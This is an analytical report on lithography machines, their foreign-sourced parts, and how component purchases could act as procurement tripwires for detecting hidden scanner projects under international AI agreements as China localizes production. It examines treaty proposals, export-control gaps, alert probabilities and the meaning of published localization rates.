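# Procurement tripwires for hidden lithography machines as China replaces imported parts

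## Lithography machines, their parts and the idea of a register

A lithography machine, also called a scanner, prints the pattern of an electronic circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon coated with light-sensitive material. Every advanced chip, including those that train and run AI systems, passes through such machines dozens of times. ASML of the Netherlands and Canon and Nikon of Japan dominate the market, and only ASML sells the most advanced kind.

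Several proposals for international agreements on AI would cap or track AI chip production, and they depend on the scarcity of lithography machines. A state that wanted chips outside such an agreement could try to build its own machine in secret, but it might still have to buy some of the parts abroad. If outsiders can see such a purchase and connect it to the project, the purchase works as a procurement tripwire. Export controls have shut China out of the market for the best machines, and it is now replacing imported parts with domestic ones, a process known as localization. Each part that Chinese firms learn to make removes a purchase that someone abroad might have noticed.

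### How the machines print, and why AI chips need them

Inside the machine, light falls on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer, which has a coating called photoresist. The light changes the chemistry of the photoresist where it lands, so that a developer liquid washes away either the exposed or the unexposed areas. Other tools then etch or fill the uncovered parts of the wafer, and the chipmaker coats it again for the next layer.

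How fine the pattern can be depends mostly on the light. Engineers use a rule of thumb that goes back to the physicist Lord Rayleigh:

smallest line width ≈ k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and physics keeps it above 0.25 for a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines usually work at 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV keeps that wavelength but puts water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises NA. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines change the light itself, to 13.5 nanometres, and the newest of them, high-NA EUV, widen the cone again. With k₁ at 0.3 the rule gives roughly these limits:

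| Type | Wavelength (nm) | Typical NA | Finest line in one exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 62 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 |

(Labels such as "7-nanometre chip" are names for product generations. They match no particular width on the chip.)

The jump from 43 to 12 is why advanced AI chips use EUV. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* reports that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain parts made with EUV, and describes ASML's monopoly as the prize of a 30-year race. US pressure blocked what would have been China's first delivery of an EUV machine, to the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC in 2019, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

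A chipmaker can make advanced chips without EUV by splitting one dense layer into several sparser ones and printing them in turn with an immersion DUV machine, though this takes more steps and ruins more chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes EUV machines as "required to print modern AI chips", but also warns that SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, are acquiring and repurposing immersion DUV machines. These statements are consistent if "required" means required to make the best chips in large numbers at a tolerable cost; the Institute puts Huawei's output at a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. An agreement that listed only EUV machines would therefore leave out the machines on which China's advanced chips now depend.

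### From light source to wafer

The light source in a DUV machine is a gas laser that emits directly at 193 nanometres. The main foreign suppliers are Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, and Gigaphoton of Japan. No such laser exists at 13.5 nanometres, the EUV wavelength, so an EUV machine fires a powerful laser, made by the German firm Trumpf, at 50,000 droplets of tin a second inside a source vessel that Cymer developed. Each droplet turns into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light.

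The optics gather the light, spread it evenly over the mask and project the shrunken image. Carl Zeiss of Germany makes them for ASML, which bought nearly 25% of the Zeiss optics subsidiary in 2016. DUV machines use lenses, but EUV machines have to use mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. Nikkei Asia calls the projection mirror the smoothest surface ever made. Zeiss told the outlet that the optical system of a high-NA machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce.

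Air absorbs EUV light too, so the whole path from the tin droplets to the wafer has to be kept in a vacuum by pumps. The best-known supplier of these pumps for EUV is Edwards, a British firm owned by Sweden's Atlas Copco. DUV light passes easily through gas. An order for high-end vacuum pumps could therefore be a sign of an EUV project, but it would be of very little use for detecting an immersion DUV one.

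During exposure, one stage sweeps the mask through the beam at very high acceleration while another moves the wafer in step with it. The wafer stage positions the wafer to within less than a nanometre, checking and adjusting its position 20,000 times a second. The Dutch company VDL is the key supplier for the wafer stage and the robot arms that load it.

The last item is photoresist, which is applied to the wafer and is not part of the machine. Pan, in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, writes that Japanese suppliers dominate the market for high-end resists; JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are two of them. A factory has to keep buying resist for as long as it prints chips, whereas a machine's builder buys the lens only once.

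An EUV machine is usually said to contain over 100,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers. Nikkei Asia reports "millions of components" for the high-NA version, which weighs 150 tonnes and is 14 metres long. The two figures are for different models and probably also use different definitions of a part, which could mean a finished laser module or every screw in it. A high-NA machine costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

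ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that most people who work on the light source have no idea how the optics work, and that copying an EUV machine within a few years would be extremely difficult. Fouquet has a commercial interest in that view, but independent specialists quoted alongside him agree that fitting the parts together is hard in itself. A country could make every part at home and still fail to build a working scanner. The reverse case matters more for a tripwire, because engineers who have mastered the assembly but still need one foreign mirror or pump leave a trace each time they order it.

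### Why an agreement would keep a register

Proposals to limit AI development by treaty mostly work through hardware. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, so a treaty body that knows where the chips are can check what they are being used for. This works only if the body also knows about new chips, which come from factories ("fabs") that need lithography machines. That is the reason for the idea of a register, a list of every lithography machine on the parties' territory, with its location, type and a serial number that inspectors can check.

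*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out two uses for such a list. Inspectors who find an EUV machine at a site know what kind of chips the site can make, and the number of machines sets a ceiling on how many. In a purely illustrative example, a machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time makes 438,000 exposures a year. If each finished wafer needs 20 exposures, that is 21,900 wafers. With 60 large AI chips on a wafer, half of them usable, the machine supports about 650,000 chips a year, provided that the other tools, the memory and the packaging keep pace. A crude domestically built scanner with a tenth of that output would still support about 65,000, so even one undeclared machine matters.

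A register of the EUV machines that ASML has sold would be easy to compile, because there is one seller, there are few buyers, and a 150-tonne machine is hard to lose. Even so, the machines' locations can be disputed. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML rejected the suggestion and denied ever having shipped an EUV scanner to the country, according to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026). Inspectors could settle a dispute like this by using serial numbers to check whether every machine that ASML has built is where the register lists it.

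A count of ASML's machines can be accurate and still miss a Chinese-made scanner running in an undeclared building, because that scanner was never in a foreign seller's records. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei and two partner firms are developing an immersion DUV machine and ultimately want a Chinese EUV machine as well. Developing these machines openly would not breach a register as long as China listed the ones it built. To find a machine that China leaves out, the other parties need evidence from outside the register.

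### Baker's scheme for finding secret production

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest early account of where that evidence could come from. Baker imagines a treaty under which states report to an international organisation the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of all cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them". Baker then lists the ways a state could cheat and matches each with methods of detection, most of which have close parallels in nuclear arms control. Baker calls the result "not a policy suggestion" and intends it to show that familiar methods could provide reliable checks.

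To catch a state that declares its chip-making machines honestly but understates what they produce, Baker would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, watch what the fab buys, and monitor everything that leaves the site. To find an extra machine hidden inside a declared fab, inspectors would search the building, compare it with its declared layout to reveal secret rooms, and check incoming shipments for machines or their components. Inspectors would also attend the destruction of scrapped machines, because a state might pretend to scrap one and keep it.

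A wholly undeclared fab offers no gate to stand at, and here Baker lists three methods:

- National technical means, a treaty term for satellites and other remote intelligence, to look for signs of secret construction.
- Monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, to find purchases of machines or materials that no declared fab accounts for.
- Challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a suspect site, to settle whether the suspicion is right.

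The methods depend on one another. Neither a satellite image of a large, well-guarded industrial building nor an unexplained order for chip-making materials proves much alone, but together they may justify an inspection. Interviews and tips from human sources support all the methods. Baker tentatively judges the whole system, which also covers hidden data centres, to be highly reliable, with at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to hold and use many AI chips in secret.

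That judgement is harder to accept for the home-built scanner. Baker's supplier monitoring looks for purchases of machines and materials. If a state builds its own scanner and makes its own photoresist and other materials, there are no such foreign sales to detect. Monitors would have to watch the firms that sell lasers, mirrors, stages and pumps instead. Baker's scheme deals with components only at the gates of declared fabs, so watching the foreign trade in scanner parts would extend it to a case it does not work out. That extension could work only if the builder still needs foreign parts.

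### What later proposals assume

Later writers mostly treat secret production as too hard to be an urgent worry. In one line of a long table in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. Elsewhere they explain that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and that tracking critical items such as EUV machines would likely make it feasible to prevent covert production "for years". This depends on how much the monitors cover and on whether other ways of making chips become viable, which they think highly capable AI could make more likely. They also propose a registry of key production facilities and the tracking of component parts, though they rate tracking parts as only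 moderately feasible.

The most detailed legal text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment expressly includes lithography. Article VI deals with production:

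- The treaty's technical body coordinates the monitoring of chip factories and "key inputs", so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". Where monitoring is impossible, AI chip production stops.
- Any sale or transfer of AI chip manufacturing equipment needs authorisation. Between parties there is no presumption of approval, and the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, has to agree by consensus after weighing the risk of diversion or of withdrawal from the treaty.
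- For transfers to outsiders the presumption is denial.

The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips, which have a presumption of approval when sold between parties. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many years. They particularly fear that a country will join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

The draft has gaps in its coverage of home-built scanners. Article V sets up a register of AI chip clusters, but no article sets up an equivalent for lithography machines, although the commentary suggests EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor. The permit rule applies to a "sale or transfer", so it may not cover a state laboratory that builds a scanner and uses it on site. The general clause on unmonitored supply chains would still cover this case, and Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication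 of AI-relevant chips. Immersion DUV machines are also hard to classify, because Article VI leaves trade between parties in equipment for advanced non-AI chips unrestricted, and the same machine can print a phone processor or an AI chip. An annex that has not yet been written would have to set the boundary between restricted and unrestricted trade.

The commentary calls the AI chip supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", but warns against overstating this because China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. It plausibly concludes that monitoring *existing* production still seems quite feasible, but it does not consider how a maturing Chinese supply chain would affect the claim about secret replication.

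Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight such proposals and found that six track chip production but only two include export controls on fab equipment. They say covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the fabs required are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Their main concern is that as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, a violation will take fewer chips, and a smaller and cruder fab will become worth hiding. They think tracking chipmaking equipment would help then, though they expect hidden data centres to defeat inspectors sooner than hidden fabs do.

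All these judgements depend on a few firms in a few countries making the things a chip factory needs, which is true now but which Chinese industrial policy aims to change. Wasil and colleagues come closest to recognising the consequence when they name local chip manufacture as a way to evade checks on customs data. Making the parts of lithography machines locally would evade those checks in the same way.

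## What makes a foreign purchase a usable warning

A builder who still needs foreign parts will place many orders abroad, and most of them will mean nothing to the people who see them. A purchase works as a procurement tripwire only if it passes three tests:

- *Necessity*: the project cannot do without buying the part abroad.
- *Visibility*: somebody outside the project sees the sale.
- *Specificity*: the part has few other uses, so the sale points to a lithography machine and not to any of a thousand ordinary factories.

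Necessity is harder to satisfy than it seems, because a project that needs foreign lasers may have nothing to order for years if it stocked up before the agreement took effect. A project also usually needs a kind of part rather than one firm's version of it. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, notes in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, that toolmakers often design their machines to take competing parts from several vendors. Monitors who can see orders to only four of five pump makers therefore gain little, because a careful buyer will go to the fifth.

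Specificity depends on who else may lawfully buy the part. If an agreement lets China build declared scanners, its toolmakers will order foreign lasers and stages openly, and a hidden project could add a few units to their orders. Those sales would look lawful even though the parts are useless for anything but lithography. Monitors could check for this by comparing sales with the register. If China declares ten new scanners and foreign makers report selling it 14 projection lenses, four lenses are unaccounted for. This check works much better for lenses than for pumps, because each scanner needs only one lens, which lasts for years, while factories replace pumps and keep spares.

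### Tripwires, chokepoints and bans

Debates about export controls mostly concern chokepoints, parts whose few suppliers can stop a project by refusing to sell. Zeiss optics are the clearest case. ASML told investors that without Zeiss "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business", as quoted in a 2025 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

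A tripwire works even if the sale goes through, but unlike a chokepoint, it needs someone to notice the sale and report it. If ten firms made interchangeable versions of a part, one firm's refusal to sell would not stop a project, but the part could still be a good tripwire if it had few other uses and all ten firms reported their orders.

An export ban may stop a sale without revealing that anyone wanted the part. A buyer who knows about the ban has no reason to approach the manufacturer, and instead gives up, has the part made domestically or goes to a smuggler. Governments learn of the attempt only if a seller reports a refused enquiry or investigators catch the smuggler.

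A duty to report sales creates a record without blocking any sale. The House Select Committee recommends a similar duty for complete chipmaking tools that companies may still sell to China. Exporters would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Extending that duty to scanner parts would help a treaty's monitors even if every sale went ahead.

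### A pump, a lens and a used scanner

A general-purpose vacuum pump makes a poor tripwire. An EUV project needs pumps, but it can buy ordinary models from many makers, often through a distributor, so the manufacturer may never learn who the user is. Even a manufacturer that did would have little reason to be suspicious, because laboratories, coating plants and most other chipmaking tools use the same pumps. An order for a pump built to a scanner maker's own specification would be a stronger warning.

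A custom projection lens seems ideal by comparison. The lens maker has to know the wavelength, numerical aperture and image size, which together reveal its purpose, and almost nobody outside lithography wants such a lens. Chinese toolmakers also need these lenses. The House Select Committee writes that, lacking optics of Zeiss quality, they have looked for novel but less efficient solutions.

A hidden project would know that the few possible lens sellers are all alert, so it would expect a refusal and a report, and would probably never place the order. Monitors would then see no suspicious lens orders whether the project did not exist, had stalled, or had found a Chinese lens maker. In the last case, the only foreign purchase left might be something the lens maker needs, such as a polishing machine.

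A second-hand scanner that is already in China fails on visibility because it changes hands without crossing a border, and the foreign manufacturer saw only the original sale. Many such machines exist. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, about 70% of the company's worldwide sales of that type. It had bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Ball, a former White House adviser, testified at the same hearing (*Export Control Loopholes*, 2025) that Chinese buyers either stockpile older immersion models or divert them to more advanced production lines.

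A used scanner also weakens the necessity test for other purchases, because a builder can take out its lens, stages and laser instead of buying them separately. The builders of an EUV prototype in Shenzhen reportedly used second-hand parts. But each scanner yields only one projection lens, so stripping scanners for parts suits a prototype better than a fleet. It also leaves a gap in the register, if the register covers DUV machines and inspectors check serial numbers.

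Operators may again buy some parts abroad to keep a used scanner running. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the lasers in DUV machines wear out and authorised vendors such as Cymer and Gigaphoton supply replacements. It also describes a thriving trade in parts from unauthorised vendors and names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese substitute. So even these orders may not reach anyone who would report them.

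### Who sees the sale

The seller knows most about the part but may know very little about the buyer. Sellers hold sales data that outsiders rarely see. Over 11 months, the House Select Committee obtained such data from the five largest makers of chipmaking tools and found that five Chinese companies on US restriction lists had been among the top customers of each toolmaker. The toolmakers already had these figures, but the committee had to ask for them. Sellers also have a reason not to look too closely at their buyers, since China provided 39% of the five toolmakers' combined revenue in 2024. These companies sell whole tools, and component makers may depend on China more or less than they do.

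Buyers' names are a weak guide because checking them against an official list will not catch a newly founded firm. The committee describes Chinese firms obscuring which entity is buying, and found that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted customers to newer substitute firms, which the US government restricted only later. The committee does not allege that Lam or any other toolmaker broke the law. McGuire's testimony calls one firm, GTX Semiconductor, a "cut out" created to get round the restrictions on its parent, a listed research centre.

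Licensing offices see only sales that legally require a licence, but they see those in detail. Applicants normally have to state the item, quantity, price, buyer, final user and intended use. Officials can ask questions, attach conditions or refuse. They can also compare applications from different sellers in their own country, so they may notice that the same unknown firm wants both a laser and a stage. But an official in Tokyo does not automatically see the applications that a counterpart in The Hague has received.

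Customs services see nearly every lawful shipment, but in a form that is little use for detecting hidden lithography machines. Under the Harmonized System, the classification of goods that almost all countries use, heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductor wafers, chips and flat-panel displays, and code 8486.90 covers their parts and accessories. A published figure under this code typically gives the value and quantity of one month's trade between two countries. It can show, for example, that Japan shipped more chip-equipment parts to China in May than in April.

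The figure leaves out the seller, the buyer and the function of the part. A wafer stage, a spare robot arm for an etching tool and a bracket for a display-panel machine may all be in the same total. It also misses some of the most interesting parts, because the system's rules normally put vacuum pumps under the heading for pumps and lasers and lenses in the chapter for optical instruments. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026), a market study of equipment imports, reports slower growth and a concentration of imports in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. Such data are useful for following an industry but far too coarse for finding one building.

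The individual declarations behind the totals are much better evidence, since they name the exporter and the recipient and describe the goods. Officers in the exporting country can search them once they have a name or a product. China's customs service holds the matching import records, but it is part of the government under suspicion. If a distributor in a third country resells the part, the link between the maker and the final buyer may not appear in either set of records.

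Unlike the other sources, intelligence services can supply a reason to connect a buyer's name with a hidden project. They may intercept a message or recruit an engineer, then look for purchases that match what they learned. But their knowledge is patchy, and they may withhold it to protect the source. A treaty body might hear only that a certain site deserves attention, without evidence it could show the other parties.

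### The gap in component rules

McGuire's testimony of November 2025 describes a large difference between what American suppliers may sell to China and what allied suppliers may. The United States bans exports of sophisticated components to anywhere in China if the components are "specially designed" for the advanced tools it also bans. It has also put the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. These listings block shipments of even many less specialised parts.

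Allied governments had adopted only the country-wide rule. McGuire told the subcommittee that, apart from components specially designed for tools under country-wide control, "there are no restrictions on exports of allied components to China". Japanese and European suppliers could therefore sell most components to Chinese toolmakers that American firms needed a licence to supply. Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of these parts, so Japan was an obvious alternative for buyers.

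The exception for specially designed parts matters for a tripwire because those parts are the most specific to lithography. By McGuire's account, it would cover many parts made for EUV machines but not parts made for the older immersion DUV models that companies could still ship to China. Ball adds that American and allied firms may sell China some subcomponents even of EUV machines. Ball does not name them, but they presumably have enough other uses to escape the "specially designed" label. Both witnesses were arguing for tighter controls and were concerned with the supply of parts to Chinese toolmakers rather than detection, but the same gap also makes detection harder.

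A sale without a licence leaves a thinner record. The seller has an invoice, the carrier has freight papers and the customs service has a declaration. These documents name the buyer but seldom give the reason for the purchase, and officials usually read them only after something else has made them suspicious. Licensing requires a trained official to consider who the buyer is and why it wants the part before shipment, a review that may otherwise never happen.

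The American rules on components have not changed much since the testimony. According to ChinaTalk, as of mid-2026 Washington had made no substantive update to its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. A September 2025 rule would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, which bears on the problem of new names. The government suspended it that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The newest chip rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary covers chip exports, remote use of data centres and contract chipmakers, but not parts for toolmaking.

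Evidence on the Japanese and Dutch rules is less direct. India Weekly reported that in early 2026 members of Congress were still urging the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on all equipment and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously". ChinaTalk found that both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs. These accounts suggest that the gap remained open, but they come from the American side and describe it in general terms, so they could easily omit a Japanese or Dutch amendment on a single part.

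The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could close much of the gap. The House text from April, Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would have government agencies review each year which tools and components are chokepoints. Its listed candidates include deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer flat. The United States would press allied governments to control the selected items, and would extend its own controls to those items if the allies had not controlled them within 240 days.

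Congress has not passed the bill. Its supporters have tied it to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that it might slip to the following year. The article also said the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it. The House text also calls for a presumption of denial, so it is mainly a plan for chokepoints. Whether tighter controls would lengthen the procurement window is a separate question.

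### The chance of at least one alert

A single purchase may easily escape notice, but a project that makes many purchases takes the risk many times. Let nᵢ be the number of purchases of part i, and qᵢ the chance that someone both notices one of them and understands what it is for. Each purchase then escapes with probability 1 − qᵢ. If the purchases are independent, the chance that all of them escape is the product of these probabilities, which gives

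chance of at least one alert = 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ)^(nᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all the different parts are multiplied together. Of the three tests, necessity determines n, because a part that the project can make at home or take from stock adds no purchases. Visibility and specificity together determine q. If outsiders see half of all sales and recognise the purpose of one in ten of those, q is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

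Suppose q, the chance that a purchase sets off an alert, is 0.05 for every part. A project that needs 20 foreign purchases then has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alert. With 8 purchases the chance is 34%, and with 4 it is 19%. Replacing four imported parts lowers the chance by about 8 percentage points for a project that started with 20 purchases, but by about 15 points for one that started with 8. A tripwire may therefore seem to work well through the early years of localization and then fail quickly.

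It also matters a great deal which parts remain. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the 20 purchases are 18 pumps with q at 0.02 and two lenses with q at 0.3:

| Foreign purchases still needed | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|
| 18 pumps and 2 lenses | 66% |
| 2 lenses only | 51% |
| 18 pumps only | 30% |

Two lens purchases are more useful to the monitors than 18 pump purchases, but a count of the imported parts China has replaced would not show this.

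Assuming that the purchases are independent can overstate the chance of an alert. If a project buys everything through one front company with a convincing cover story, a story that gets the first order through will probably work for the rest. In the extreme case, 20 purchases test the cover story only once, so the chance of an alert stays at 5%.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose half the front companies are good, with q at 0.01, and half are poor, with q at 0.09. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of an alert over 20 purchases falls from 64% to about 52%. Any shared factor of this kind lowers the chance, because the extra alerts from poor fronts don't make up for those that good fronts avoid.

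Using one buyer also creates a risk for the project. Once an investigator identifies the front company, all its other orders become evidence. An unknown firm that orders a laser, a stage and precision optics is also far more suspicious than three firms that each order one of them, if anyone can see all three orders. At present the sellers and licensing offices are in different countries, so probably nobody can. Sharing records between governments would raise q specifically for projects that rely on a single buyer.

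### False alarms

The formula counts only the alerts that hidden projects set off. Monitors would also flag innocent buyers, who far outnumber hidden projects. Suppose suppliers make 10,000 lawful sales of a type of part in a year, the screening system wrongly flags 1% of them, and a hidden project makes 20 illicit purchases with q at 0.05. The system would produce about 100 false flags and one true one. Despite the low error rate, an investigator who picks up one of these flags would have roughly a 1% chance of looking at the hidden project.

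This also affects q, because someone has to review the files. An analyst with 101 files and time for 20 will probably never open the right one. McGuire and the House Select Committee both ask Congress for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement and analysis, and a treaty's monitors would have a similar need.

Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of flags but usually let more illicit purchases through. Watching a more specific part works better. If only 50 projection lenses are lawfully sold in a year, the same 1% error rate gives an average of 0.5 false flags. With q at 0.3, two illicit purchases give an average of 0.6 true flags, so a flag is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

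For common parts, the monitors would need a second, independent clue. Suppose every hidden project takes delivery at a guarded industrial site with no declared fab, and so does one in a hundred innocent buyers. Checking addresses would then cut the 100 false flags to about one and keep the true one. Even odds of finding a hidden project might justify one of the short-notice inspections in Baker's scheme. Requests based on the pump order alone would be wrong 99 times in 100, and the inspected state would soon stop agreeing to them.

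## What a localization percentage does and does not measure

The chance of an alert depends on how many foreign purchases a hidden project still has to make. Published localization rates do not reliably show this. Chinese industry bodies, brokers, market researchers and toolmakers count different things when they calculate the rates, and a builder could still depend on one foreign part when every published rate is high, or buy nothing abroad when the rates are low.

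### One machine, several rates

Take an invented immersion DUV machine with ten parts, whose values add up to 100:

| Part | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Imported | 40 |
| Laser | Domestic | 15 |
| Wafer stage | Domestic | 12 |
| Mask stage | Domestic | 8 |
| Illumination optics | Domestic | 7 |
| Frame | Domestic | 5 |
| Control electronics | Domestic | 5 |
| Wafer-handling robot | Domestic | 4 |
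| Water system | Domestic | 2 |
| Cooling system | Domestic | 2 |

Nine of the ten parts are domestic, so the rate by number is 90%. The rate by value is 60%, because the foreign lens makes up 40% of the parts' total value. The lens price is invented but plausible, since optics made up about 30% of the world market for chip-tool subsystems in early 2026, according to the French market-research firm Yole Group's *Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems Monitor* (2026). If a Chinese firm assembles the machine and sells it to a Chinese chipmaker, statistics on tool purchases will count the whole machine as domestic, a rate of 100%. All three rates are correct, and the builder still needs one foreign lens for every machine.

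A second builder might make the lens, laser, stages and illumination optics at home but import the other five parts, which are fairly ordinary industrial goods. Its localization rate by number is 50%, far below the first builder's. But with the illustrative chances used earlier, 0.3 per lens purchase and 0.02 per pump purchase, the first builder has a 51% chance of setting off an alert while building two machines, and the second has an 18% chance. Rates by value, 60% for the first builder and 82% for the second, happen to rank them correctly. They would mislead if a builder still had to import a crystal that was worth 1% of the machine but that only one foreign firm could grow.

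A localization rate also depends on which tier of components is counted. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知* (2025) gives one official Chinese definition of a domestic product, which has applied to government purchases since January 2026. Under this definition, the domestic share of a product's cost is normally calculated from second-tier components, which are the parts of its parts. If a second-tier component comes from a plant in China, its entire cost counts as domestic, even if the plant has a foreign owner or uses imported materials. In a scanner, the laser would be a first-tier component and an optics module inside the laser would be a second-tier one. If that module were made in China, the cost of an imported crystal inside it would count as domestic.

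The finance ministry has five years to set the required share for each product, and until it does, a product qualifies if a firm makes it in China. The notice counts assembly if it turns components into a new product with its own name and use, although Zhou warns in *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”*, a guide for foreign businesses, that mere assembly is not enough. Under the notice, a scanner assembled in Shanghai around a foreign lens would qualify today.

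Some toolmakers publish localization rates for their own parts. The Shanghai firm AMEC claimed in 2024 that it bought 60% of the parts for its etching tools in China, and 80% of those for its machines that grow crystal layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer*. If a chipmaker buys 35% of its tools from Chinese firms, and 60% of the value of those tools is domestic, 21% of its equipment budget pays for Chinese content.

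AMEC also has a goal for coverage, which counts types of equipment. Its chairman wants the company to offer more than 60% of the categories of high-end chipmaking equipment within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A 28-nanometre production line uses about 120 types of tool, according to *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). If the scanner were the only type not made in China, the line would be 99% domestic by type.

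### The industry-wide figures

The most quoted rate comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association and appears in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) cites a Japanese press report for the government's 2027 target. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* and *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a note by the broker Bernstein, give different estimates of the current rate.

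Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain* also looks at what is inside the tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared sales worldwide. For lithography alone, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* and Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) give very different localization rates.

| Rate | What it counts | Where it appears |
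|---|---|---|
| 35% in 2025, 25% in 2024 | Chinese-made tools among those used or bought in China | TrendForce |
| 23.2% in 2025, 8% in 2021 | Chinese-made tools in China's equipment market | Yole Group |
| 21% in 2025, 16% in 2024 | The same, for wafer-processing tools | Lin and colleagues |
| 70% by 2027 (target) | Tools for mature processes only | TrendForce |
| 13.5% in 2024 | Chinese-made subsystems among those used by Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers | Yole Group |
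| 4% in 2024 | Chinese share of world sales of i-line lithography machines, an older type | CSET |
| 18% in 2025 | Lithography in China, basis not stated | Tom's Hardware |
| Under 5% in 2025 | Lithography in China's equipment market | Yole Group |

Accounts differ on whether the 35% describes the tools that chipmakers bought in 2025 or all the tools in their fabs. Gao, in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, refers to equipment "used" that year, while Tom's Hardware refers to purchases. Purchases are more likely, because if half of all new tools were Chinese, the stock of tools in Chinese fabs would have to grow by two-thirds in one year to raise the domestic share from 25% to 35%.

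A localization rate based on a year's purchases can change for reasons unrelated to Chinese toolmakers' skill. If Chinese firms sell $10 billion of tools every year while foreign sales drop from $40 billion to $30 billion because chipmakers have already stocked up, the rate rises from 20% to 25%. Lin and colleagues see signs of such early buying. ASML and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, face little Chinese competition, yet their revenue from China fell in 2025 after years of rapid growth.

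The association's much higher rate is harder to explain. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at the Chinese broker Soochow, forecast 22% for 2025, which puts three estimates between 21% and about 23%. Financial News (2026) reports that Deloitte China also gives 35%, but Deloitte may be repeating the association's figure. Deloitte's estimate of $55.9 billion for the Chinese market implies about $19.6 billion of Chinese-made tools, while Yole's estimate of $46.7 billion implies $10.8 billion. Deloitte's figures for the market and for Chinese-made tools are both about $9 billion higher than Yole's, so the two would nearly agree if Deloitte included a group of mostly Chinese tools that Yole leaves out. This explanation is a guess, but figures for 2024 also suggest it.

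Ye and colleagues put Chinese toolmakers' total sales in 2024 at 85.3 billion yuan, or roughly $12 billion. This is 24% of the $49.5 billion that China spent on tools that year, close to the association's 25%. But they also report that five foreign firms held just over 75% of the Chinese market. If those shares are for the same year, they leave less than 1% for all other foreign sellers, including Nikon and Canon. The Chinese total probably includes exports or other sales outside this market. A little above 20% is therefore the safer estimate of the share of tool spending that Chinese chipmakers directed to domestic suppliers in 2025.

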